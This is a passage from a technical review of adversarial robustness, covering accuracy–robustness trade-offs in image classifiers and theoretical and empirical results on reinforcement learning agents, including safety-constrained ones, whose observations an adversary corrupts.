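As the weight grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by less than 2 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points.

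TRADES also improved on the best trade-off available at the time. On a larger network with a weight of 1, it reached 88.6% standard accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under the same type of attack. An ordinary network of the larger design scored 95.3% on unaltered images.

### Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one

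Another way to improve the balance is to combine two trained networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that an ordinary and a robust network assign to each class:

(1 − α) · ordinary probability + α · robust probability

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on unaltered images. In one CIFAR-10 network, the probabilities of the top two classes differed by an average of 0.77 for correct answers under attack and 0.43 for wrong answers on unaltered images.

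Suppose the robust network's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6. Under attack, the ordinary network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, while the robust network gives the right class 0.85 and that wrong class 0.08. The mixture gives the right class 0.51 and the wrong one 0.45, so it still classifies the image correctly. On an unaltered image, the robust network might give a wrong class 0.55 and the right class 0.35. If the ordinary network gives the right class 0.98, the mixture gives it 0.60 and the wrong class at most 0.35, which corrects the error. In general, the mixture is correct whenever the robust network's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here.

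Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to choose α for each image. The table compares the mixture with its two components on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary component | 98.5% | not reported |
| Robust component | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Mixture | 95.2% | 68.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached a standard accuracy of 85.2%, ten points above its robust component, but lost about four points of robust accuracy. The trade-off was worse with weaker components. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, standard accuracy rose by 6.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 10.3.

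A complicated defence can appear robust because standard attacks miss its weak points. Bai and colleagues cite another CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% under an attack designed for it. They therefore tested the mixture from the weaker-component experiment with an attack that targets the network that sets α. Its robust accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

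They also prove that if no perturbed image could have come from two classes, some rule for choosing α makes the mixture right whenever either component is right. The mixture would then match the ordinary network's standard accuracy and the robust network's robust accuracy. But the rule in the proof uses the true label, so the proof doesn't give a way to learn one.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary network with a robust one without training a third. It reduces the ordinary network's output to a vote for one class and transforms the robust network's scores to increase the weight of its confident answers relative to its less confident ones. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers. On CIFAR-100, the combination's standard accuracy was 7.9 points higher than the robust network's, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower, at 41.8%.

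Mixed classifiers have the smallest gaps to the best ordinary model on all three ℓ∞ tracks. Adaptive smoothing is 4.3 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100, and MixedNUTS is 9.5 behind on ImageNet. (Bunzel credits the CIFAR-10 result to MixedNUTS, but the accuracy is adaptive smoothing's.) The gaps are smaller partly because the ordinary component can learn from very large image collections that robust training has used less.

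### Training methods from 2026

Recent changes to adversarial training have brought smaller gains. Wang and colleagues found that images near the decision boundary need only weak perturbations. Their method, RAAT, combines this finding with a new penalty that uses two altered copies of an image, such as different crops. It penalizes the network when its output on a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies.

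With RAAT added to an existing method, an 18-layer network reached a standard accuracy of 82.8% and a robust accuracy of 51.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the most robust earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.9% and 28.1%, compared with 56.4% and 27.6%. An ordinary network of similar size scores about 95% on CIFAR-10, about 12 points more than the standard accuracy with RAAT. On Tiny ImageNet, with a larger network, RAAT was 1.3 points more robust than TRADES but 1.8 points less accurate on unaltered images.

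In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a network that already classifies ordinary images well and adjust only the 5% or so of its parameters that respond most strongly to adversarial examples. On one vision transformer, this gave higher robust accuracy under all four attacks than adjusting every parameter. These parameters also matter for ordinary classification. When the researchers set the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7% and standard accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%.

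### How far more data and computing power can go

Larger training sets have improved robust classifiers more than most changes to the training objective have. In results that Bai, Anderson and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES on the standard dataset reached 85.3% standard accuracy and 57.2% robust accuracy. Adding unlabelled photographs raised these to 91.1% and 65.9%. A later network, trained with images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), reached 93.3% and 70.7%. These gains are consistent with the theory that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning.

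To find out how far this can continue, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the results with a formula that, for generated images of perfect quality, becomes

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

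The fit showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher. The best network, trained with more computation, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader of July 2026 has the same architecture and almost the same standard accuracy.

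The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their largest training runs used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation than they tested. The formula also describes only one family of networks trained with TRADES, and a different method could have a lower E. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports diminishing returns among models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

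### Attacked images that people misread

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the attack changes what the picture shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the best network. They got about 64% right, and each scored at least 21 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the match may be a coincidence, since the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

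The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. These figures are rough because the only human participants were three members of the research team.

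The finding weakens one argument that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separate, which is that people would still recognise each object after any change of 8 colour steps. About 280 attacked images seem to be exceptions. Changes of this size can't make any two images in the dataset identical, but they might make a horse look like a real photograph of another animal. If such photographs occur, a robust classifier will wrongly label them "horse", which will reduce its standard accuracy. The study didn't measure how often they occur.

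Robust networks still classify some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. Another 17 robust models agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while the participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik chose the images to provoke disagreement, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

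## Can an agent act optimally when its observations are corrupted?

An agent with corrupted observations can lose much of its reward even when it has no safety constraint to satisfy, because its errors can compound.

### An adversary that can disguise every state

In the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues, each state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. B(s) need not be the set of states within distance ε of s. The adversary shows the same state every time the agent is in s.

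The example has three states, S1, S2 and S3. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state (from S3 it moves back to S1). It earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With accurate observations, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from every starting state.

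If the adversary can show any state as any other, the agent earns nothing. The adversary shows S1 as S2, so the agent stays in S1, and it shows S2 and S3 as S1, so the agent moves when it should stay. The table compares the agent's policy with four that ignore their observations and so earn the same with or without an attack.

| Policy | Reward under the worst attack, from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
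|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for accurate observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails when an adversary can corrupt the agent's observations. In their example, the agent chooses whether to stay or move. Any deterministic policy that responds to its observations stays when it sees one state and moves when it sees another, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. The other two deterministic policies always stay or always move, and each earns less from at least one state than a policy that chooses by coin flip.

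They also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must stay whatever it sees, because the adversary could exploit any observation that makes it move. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S1, where choosing actions by coin flip earns 50.

The example also gives a strict limit on what any agent can earn. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in each state and the adversary always shows S2, so the observations carry no information. Whichever action the agent takes, the three states remain equally likely, so staying earns an average of 2/3 per step and moving earns 1/3. Always staying therefore earns an average of 66.7 in total, and no agent can do better, however it learns and whatever it remembers. With accurate observations the average is 100, so even the most robust agent loses a third of the reward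 under this attack.

### How much an attack can cost a given policy

The worst adversary for a fixed policy is easy to find in a small model, because choosing what to show the agent is itself a Markov decision process whose reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is much harder.

Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by measuring how much the policy's behaviour can change. Let D be the largest difference (in total variation distance) between the agent's action probabilities in any state and in a state that the adversary may show instead. D is 0 if the probabilities never change and 1 if some perturbation replaces the agent's actions entirely. From any starting state, the attack then lowers the expected reward by at most

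2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the size of the largest reward for a single step. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800. In the three-state example no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005.

The bound compares the same policy's reward with and without an attack, so a low D does not imply a high reward. The coin flip has a D of zero and loses no reward under attack, but earns only half of what the best policy earns with accurate observations. Penalising changes in behaviour could therefore make an agent more robust but less capable.

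In practice, the penalty often did no such harm. Zhang and colleagues added it to standard training algorithms and tested the agents on simulated robots. A humanoid robot trained without the penalty earned a reward of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest attack they tried. With the penalty, it earned 6,624 and 6,074. Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly. When they attacked a two-legged walker during half of its training steps, its reward without an attack fell from 4,620 to −11.

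### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which robustness does not reduce reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with accurate observations. The condition is that the action with the highest Q* is the same at s and at every state within ε of s. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the best action whichever of these states the adversary shows it, so it earns as much as it would without an attack, which is the most any policy can earn.

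This condition is analogous to r-separation for classifiers. If we group states by their best action, the groups correspond to classes, and the condition requires that the adversary can never make a state from one group look like a state from another. The three-state example violates this condition because the adversary can disguise S1 as S2, and these states need different actions. If the adversary could only swap S2 and S3, the ordinary optimal policy would still earn 100.

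The 2024 paper makes the restrictive assumption that the condition holds at every state. If the state space is connected, we can move between any two states in steps shorter than ε. The best action cannot change at any of these steps, so the same action must be best everywhere. The condition can therefore hold throughout a task only if gaps wider than ε separate the states that need different actions.

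Video games may well have such gaps. These experiments usually let the adversary change each pixel by at most one step on a brightness scale of 255, and a ball or car moving across the screen normally changes some pixels by much more. But an attack on pixels can also produce screens that never occur in the game. Two real screens that need different actions must then be more than 2ε apart, as with images, or the adversary could turn both into the same screen. A robot's position, its speed and the forces it can apply all vary continuously. Its best action usually changes slightly from each state to the next, so the condition will rarely hold. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover such robots.

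Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, drop the assumption about states and instead let the adversary show only states that have the same best action as the true one. The theorem then applies to every task of the kind they study, but only because the adversary can no longer mislead the optimal policy. Whether the result describes real attacks depends on how often a state has a neighbour within ε that needs a different action.

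### Whether the exceptional states matter

Li and colleagues argue that such exceptional states are negligible. They prove that each one lies within ε of a state where two actions are equally good or a point where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They estimate the total volume of these exceptional states at around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state space. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is one part in 10 billion.

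The proof of this rate requires Q* to be continuous and ties to occur at only finitely many points. But a tie between two actions is a single equation, Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, b), in d unknowns, and its solutions usually form a surface. The states within ε of a surface have a volume proportional to ε rather than ε^d. If the state space is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the best action depends on whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, then 20% of states are exceptional at ε = 0.1. In two or more dimensions, isolated ties can't separate a region where one action is best from a region where another is. So on a cube like this one, the ε^d rate applies only if the same action is best everywhere except at the ties.

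Even a volume proportional to ε can be large when there are many dimensions. The Atari agents in these experiments see screens of 84 × 84 grey pixels. Suppose the best action depended on whether a screen's average brightness was above one half. If all possible screens were equally likely, a budget of 1/255 per pixel could move about 75% of them across that threshold. Real screens are far from equally likely, so the figure does not apply to an actual game, but it shows that a small budget does not guarantee few exceptional states.

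Volume is also a poor guide to how much time an agent spends in these states. For example, a robot might be in a 20-metre corridor with an exit at each end. It walks 10 centimetres per step and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves, discounted by 1% for every step. The best policy is to walk to the nearer exit. If the adversary can shift the observed position by up to 10 centimetres, only the middle 20 centimetres, or 1% of the corridor, are exceptional.

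Suppose the robot starts 5 centimetres to the right of the middle. The adversary shows it a false position 5 centimetres to the left of the middle, so it steps left. It is now 5 centimetres to the left, and the adversary shows it a position 5 centimetres to the right, so it steps back. It never leaves the corridor and earns nothing. Each wrong step delays the robot by only one step and reduces its reward by about 1%, but the adversary can repeat this forever.

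The same thing can happen in any task where Q* changes gradually. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, a misled agent loses at most 2Lε per choice, because it takes the best action for a state within ε of the true one. Over a whole episode, it loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the limit for a single choice when γ is 0.99.

The corridor still has a good robust solution. The robot can flip a coin whenever its observed position is within 10 centimetres of the middle, and otherwise walk to the nearer exit. The adversary can then make it flip a coin near the middle but can never force it to walk the wrong way. From the same starting point, the robot takes about 104 steps on average under the worst attack, compared with 100 for the best policy when there is no attack. So the loss in performance from robustness can be small even when exceptional states make the ordinary optimal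 policy fail.

### Why ordinary training produces fragile agents

Ordinary training produces agents that are easy to fool, even if the ordinary optimum is often robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. The agents they study first, deep Q-networks (DQNs), estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Training makes these estimates accurate on average, but an adversary can look for observations where they are wrong.

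Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the adversary's budget lets it shift the observed state by up to 0.01, and the same action is best in every state. The network chooses that action except in slices of width 0.00001, spaced 0.01 apart. These slices cover only 0.1% of states, so the network performs nearly perfectly without an adversary. But every state is within about 0.005 of a slice, so the adversary can trigger the wrong action at every step.

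Li and colleagues construct a task in which this kind of failure is possible however small the average error is. A small maximum error rules it out, because the network ranks the best action first if every estimate is off by less than half the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Mistakes can then occur only near ties, where this difference is small. Their one-dimensional task has a single tie, so the vulnerable states extend about ε on each side of it, for a total length of about 2ε.

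Training uses the Bellman error because Q* is unknown and the distance to it cannot be measured directly. The Bellman error is the difference between the network's estimate for an action and a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. If the Bellman error is at most δ everywhere, the network's estimates are within δ/(1 − γ) of Q*. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error does not guarantee a small maximum error.

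The paper's training method, CAR-DQN, therefore tries to reduce the maximum error. For each state in a batch of experience, it searches within the budget for the observation with the largest error. It then gives more weight to the states where this error is largest. The table shows the effect of these two steps on RoadRunner, an Atari game. The last column gives the lower of the scores under two types of attack.

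| Training objective | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no search | 43,795 | 0 |
| Search, all states weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,740 |
| Search, more weight on larger errors | 49,500 | 48,050 |
| Search, only the worst state in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the protection came from the search around each state. This fits the example with slices, because a search within the budget would find a slice near every state, so even the average of the errors it found would be high. Using only the worst state in each batch is closest to the maximum in the theory, but it gave the lowest reward when there was no attack. Li and colleagues say this is because it wastes most of the data.

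### Results on games and simulated robots

The next table gives Li and colleagues' results for three ways of training agents on four Atari games, with a budget of 1/255. Each cell shows the reward without an attack, then the lower of the rewards under the same two attacks.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Zhang and colleagues' penalty | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
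| Freeway | 33.9 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 33.2 → 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 → 0 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 1,350 → 1,347 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 → 0 | 46,372 → 44,960 | 49,398 → 47,526 |

The result for Pong is the most conclusive. The agent trained with the penalty scored 21, the highest possible score, and a mathematical check showed that no perturbation within the budget could change its action on any screen in the test games. Robustness therefore did not lower its score in those games. On Freeway, the penalty lowered the reward by about 4 points, but another version of CAR-DQN scored 34.0 without an attack and 33.7 under attack, so the loss came from the training method rather than the game.

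The robust agents' higher rewards on RoadRunner are harder to interpret because part of the gain may come from extra training. These agents started from an ordinary network already trained for 6 million steps, then trained for another 4.5 million. The budget was also very small. When Li and colleagues raised it to 5/255, CAR-DQN still scored 21.0 on Pong but fell to 15,592 on RoadRunner. They hadn't trained it for the larger budget, so a better result may be possible.

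The 2025 paper extends the method to simulated robots with continuous actions. The ordinary training algorithm here is PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Each cell again gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward across six types of attack.

| Robot and budget | Ordinary PPO | Zhang and colleagues' penalty | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 → 79 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,711 → 1,652 |
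| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,622 → 336 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,755 → 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 → −213 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,053 → 4,860 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

Without an attack, CAR-PPO earned at least as much reward as ordinary PPO on three of the four robots and 6.5% less on Ant. Attacks reduced its reward by more than half on Hopper and by 38% on Ant. If the ordinary optimum were fully robust in these tasks, an ideal agent would lose nothing under attack. So either the optimum is not fully robust or training did not reach it, and we can't tell which from these results.

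The results also depend on the method's settings. For Walker2d, the table shows the result from the best of three settings for how strongly training focuses on the largest errors. The other two scored 3,247 and 3,400 without an attack, and 1,098 and 1,362 under attack. The figures under attack are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. The most damaging of Zhang and colleagues' attacks reduced the ordinary Hopper agent's score to 756, while a later attack, in which the attacker learns by trial and error, reduced it to 79.

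### Memory and additional sensors

An agent that sees observation o can infer only that the true state is one the adversary could disguise as o, so it has to respond the same way to all of those states. If one action is best in all of them, the agent loses no performance. Information that rules out some of the states can therefore reduce how much performance the agent gives up for robustness.

Memory is one source of such information, because the agent's past observations and actions limit where it can be now. Suppose the agent in the three-state example knows that it starts in S1. It can move once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 even if every observation is false. An agent without memory can't do this, because if the adversary always shows S2, the agent has to act with the same probabilities at every step. In the corridor, a robot with memory can choose an exit from its first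 reading and keep walking. The adversary can trick it into choosing the farther exit only if the robot starts within 10 centimetres of the middle, and the detour adds at most two steps.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that if there are finitely many states and actions, a best robust policy with memory exists for any given probabilities of starting in each state. They also use the three-state example to prove that there may be no policy with memory that is best from every starting state. If the adversary always shows S2, an agent that starts in S2 must stay for ever to earn 100, but an agent that starts in S1 sees the same thing and earns nothing by staying. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports similar results for problems in which observations are accurate but the effects of actions are uncertain,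 where the best policy may need memory and there may be no policy that is best from every state.

Policies with memory are much harder to compute because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the task as a game between the agent and an adversary who knows the true state, and find approximate solutions for a given start. They applied the method to small games and to Freeway, with a lookahead of 12 steps in Freeway.

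Memory is less useful against an adversary that can adapt. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) gives an example in which the adversary secretly chooses one of two rules for what the actions do. A controller without memory can do no better than flip a coin and averages a reward of 0 per step, while one with memory tries an action, works out the rule from the result and averages 0.5. If the adversary can change the rule in response to what has happened so far, the best average is 0 again. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar distinction in calculating how far observations can deviate before a policy loses more than a given amount of reward. In one version the deviation depends only on the state and the action, and in the other it can also depend on the history. The second version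 allows every deviation that the first does, so the deviation a policy can tolerate is never larger in the second.

Additional sensors can also rule out states. In the three-state example with a random start, the best robust policy averages 66.7, compared with 100 when observations are accurate. If the agent also has a reliable signal of whether it has just earned a reward, it can stay for one step to find out whether it is in S1. If it earns a reward, it is in S2 or S3 and should stay for ever. If it doesn't, it is in S1 and should move once and then stay. This policy earns 100 from S2 and S3 and 99 from S1, an average of 99.7, so the signal reduces the shortfall from 33.3 to 0.3.

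An extra sensor can't lower the best robust reward an agent can achieve, since the agent could ignore it, but it doesn't always raise that reward. If the corridor robot had a second position sensor that the adversary could also shift by 10 centimetres, the adversary could shift both readings by the same amount, and the robot would learn nothing new. To help in the worst case, the second sensor would have to be more accurate, be impossible for the adversary to alter, or measure something else, such as which exit the robot is facing.

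## When does keeping a safety limit under corrupted observations cost reward?

Robust constraint satisfaction requires caution, which lowers reward considerably on some tasks and not at all on others. Liu and colleagues developed much of the theory by comparing the best safe policy with unsafe policies that earn more reward.

### Tempting policies

A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most κ when observations are accurate, and the optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the optimal one. A problem is tempting if it has such a policy. The car with a top speed of 15 metres per second and a limit of 10 faces a tempting problem, because driving at 12 earns more than driving at 10. If its top speed were 9, no policy would be tempting, and an agent that simply maximised its reward would be safe.

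Every tempting policy is unsafe. It earns more reward than the best policy that keeps its cost within κ, so its own cost must exceed κ.

If false observations make the optimal policy earn more reward than it does with accurate ones, the agent must be breaking the limit. It is now behaving like a different policy, and no policy that keeps the limit can earn more than the optimal one. The car, for example, breaks the limit when its speedometer reads too low. Liu and colleagues therefore propose an attack that chooses false observations to maximise the agent's reward. They call it "stealthy" because an operator who monitors only task performance sees no decline.

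The argument holds only if the agent is optimal. An attack could speed up a badly trained car from 8 to 8.5 without making it unsafe. Attacks can also raise cost while lowering reward, for example by steering a robot into an obstacle. An attack designed only to lower reward may not reduce safety, and in Liu and colleagues' tests such an attack left the average cost far below the permitted level.

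### Why the optimum uses the whole cost allowance

Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Suppose κ is 5 and the best safe policy had a cost of only 2 and a reward of 10, while a tempting policy had a cost of 8 and a reward of 15. The agent could flip a coin before each episode to decide which of the two to follow. Its expected cost would be 5, which is allowed, and its expected reward would be 12.5. The first policy was therefore not the best safe one. In general, the agent follows the tempting policy π′ instead of the supposed optimum π* with probability

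α = (κ − C(π*)) / (C(π′) − C(π*))

which brings the expected cost up to κ and raises the reward.

The agent has to remember the result of the coin flip, so the proof uses a larger class of policies than usual. The result holds without this enlargement if there are finitely many states and actions, because a policy that chooses its actions at random in each state can then match the expected reward and cost of any such mixture. Liu and colleagues instead say that the enlargement is often unnecessary because the achievable combinations of reward and cost usually form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly κ. That isn't quite enough, since this policy might earn less than one with a lower cost.

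The result concerns averages. In the example, the mixed policy has an average cost of 8 in half of its episodes, well above the threshold.

If an agent's expected cost is exactly κ, any attack that raises the cost breaks the constraint. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy is vulnerable if the adversary's budget is large enough, but on some tasks no budget is large enough. Suppose κ is 0.1 and a robot can take either a short forbidden route, which has a cost of 1, or a long permitted route, which has no cost. The best policy takes the forbidden route in a random 10% of episodes. Its expected cost is exactly κ, but it ignores its observations, so corrupting them can't raise the cost.

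The result is also uninformative when κ is zero, because every safe policy then has a cost of exactly κ, including one that never moves. To measure how vulnerable such an agent is, we need to know how large an error it takes to make it act unsafely.

### A robot that stops near a wall

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and must never hit it. The robot earns 100 points, minus 2 for every centimetre between it and the wall when it stops. With an accurate distance sensor, it can stop just before contact and earn almost 100.

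Now suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to ε = 5 centimetres in either direction. If the robot stops when the sensor reads 5, the robot's true distance is between 0 and 10 centimetres, so it never hits the wall. If the sensor is accurate, the robot stops 5 centimetres away and earns 90. The loss is the maximum sensor error times the reward per centimetre, 5 × 2 = 10 points. If the sensor reads 5 centimetres too low, the robot stops 10 centimetres away and earns 80.

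No safe policy can earn more than 90 when the sensor is accurate, even if it uses memory. Suppose the robot stops at a distance of x with an accurate sensor. If it had started 5 centimetres closer, with a sensor that always read 5 too high, it would have received the same readings, made the same moves and stopped at x − 5. To be sure of missing the wall, it therefore needs x to be at least 5. (This assumes that the robot doesn't know exactly where it started. If it did, and could measure its own movements, it could ignore the sensor.)

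The loss depends on where the reward is highest. Suppose the robot instead earns 100 points at a charging point g centimetres from the wall and loses 2 points for every centimetre by which it misses. With an accurate sensor, it stops at the charging point. A robot that has to allow for the error still cannot aim closer than 5 centimetres, so with accurate readings it loses

2 · max(0, 5 − g)

points. This is 4 points if the charging point is 3 centimetres from the wall, and nothing if it is 5 or more. The robot may still miss a distant charging point when the sensor is wrong, but it would do so even without a safety limit.

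With the charging point at 3 centimetres, the problem is not tempting, because the most rewarding place to stop is safe when the sensor is accurate. Robustness still lowers the reward by 4 points. Liu and colleagues set non-tempting problems aside because ordinary training can solve them, but that is only true when observations are accurate. The choice between two routes is a tempting problem, yet robustness doesn't lower the reward there. More generally, robustness doesn't lower the reward if the best safe policy can take the same action in all the states that the adversary could make look alike. The same condition protects agents without a safety limit.

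Control engineers use the same kind of margin. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a controller has only an estimate of the system's state. It keeps that estimate inside a safe region shrunk to allow for the estimation error, which guarantees that the true state is safe too.

### The price of a tighter limit

In the first version of the wall example, each centimetre of extra margin costs 2 points. For constrained problems in general, the corresponding price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Let P(κ) be the highest reward that a policy can earn with an expected cost of at most κ. Instead of imposing the limit directly, we can charge the agent for its cost and maximise

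R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ)

With the right λ, the maximum equals P(κ). This equality is called strong duality, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for problems in which some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The same λ is the rate at which P changes with κ.

The proof relies on P being concave, meaning that each additional unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. P is concave because an agent can choose between policies at random. For example, if it flips a coin between the best policies for thresholds of 2 and 8, it meets a threshold of 5 on average and earns the average of their rewards, so P(5) is at least that average.

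Suppose false observations can add at most Δ to the cost of any policy the agent might use. An agent that keeps its ordinary cost at or below κ − Δ is then safe under attack, and it gives up at most

P(κ) − P(κ − Δ)

This loss is at least λΔ, and close to λΔ when Δ is small. For example, if P(κ) = 20√κ and κ is 4, the best reward is 40 and λ is 5. If an attack can add 1 to the cost, the agent aims for a cost of 3 and gets a reward of 34.6. It loses 5.4, slightly more than λΔ, which is 5. The agent might do better with a policy that the attack affects less. If the limit has no effect on the best policy, λ is zero and tightening the limit slightly doesn't reduce the reward, as with the charging point far from the wall.

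The reward lost to a strict ban on unsafe behaviour is harder to estimate this way. No policy can have a cost below zero, so none can stay strictly below a threshold of zero. In the example with 20√κ, λ also grows without limit as κ approaches zero, so at very low thresholds even a small safety margin can reduce reward by a large amount relative to the margin's size.

### When no policy is safe enough

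No policy satisfied the robust constraint for the car with a minimum speed, and the wall robot can face the same problem. Suppose the robot must stop within 8 centimetres of the wall without hitting it, so that a doorway stays clear. This is easy with an accurate sensor, but no policy can guarantee it when the sensor's error can be as large as 5 centimetres.

A sensor that can be off by 5 centimetres can give identical readings from two starting points 10 centimetres apart, if it reads 5 too low from the farther one and 5 too high from the nearer one. The robot then makes the same moves from both, so its stopping points are also 10 centimetres apart and cannot both be within an 8-centimetre zone. If the robot chooses its moves at random, it still fails at least half the time from one of the two starting points. The robust problem therefore has no feasible policy unless the permitted failure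 rate is at least 50%. The change is abrupt, because with an error of up to 4 centimetres the robot can stop at a reading of 4 and never fail.

If a policy fails at one error size, it also fails at all larger ones. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* uses this fact to search for the largest error size a policy can tolerate, by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible sizes.

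In larger problems, it may be hard even to find out whether a robustly safe policy exists. With several limits, this means finding the policy whose largest worst-case violation is smallest. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximate solution can be NP-hard when the effects of actions are uncertain but observations are accurate. This means no algorithm can always find one quickly unless P = NP.

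### How much cost an attack can add

Liu and colleagues also limit the damage an attack can do to a policy that is safe without one. Their limit depends on how smoothly the policy responds to its observations. Let L be the fastest rate at which the policy's action probabilities change as the observation changes (measured by total variation distance). With a budget of ε, an adversary can then change the agent's action with probability at most Lε at each step. Over a whole episode,

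C(π, ν) ≤ κ + 2LεCₘ · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

where Cₘ is the highest possible cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

With γ = 0.99 and Cₘ = 1, no policy can have a total cost above 100, the cost of being unsafe at every step. The table compares the extra cost the bound permits with the most an attack could add to a policy's cost in any task.

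| Lε | Extra cost permitted by the bound | Largest extra cost possible |
|---|---|---|
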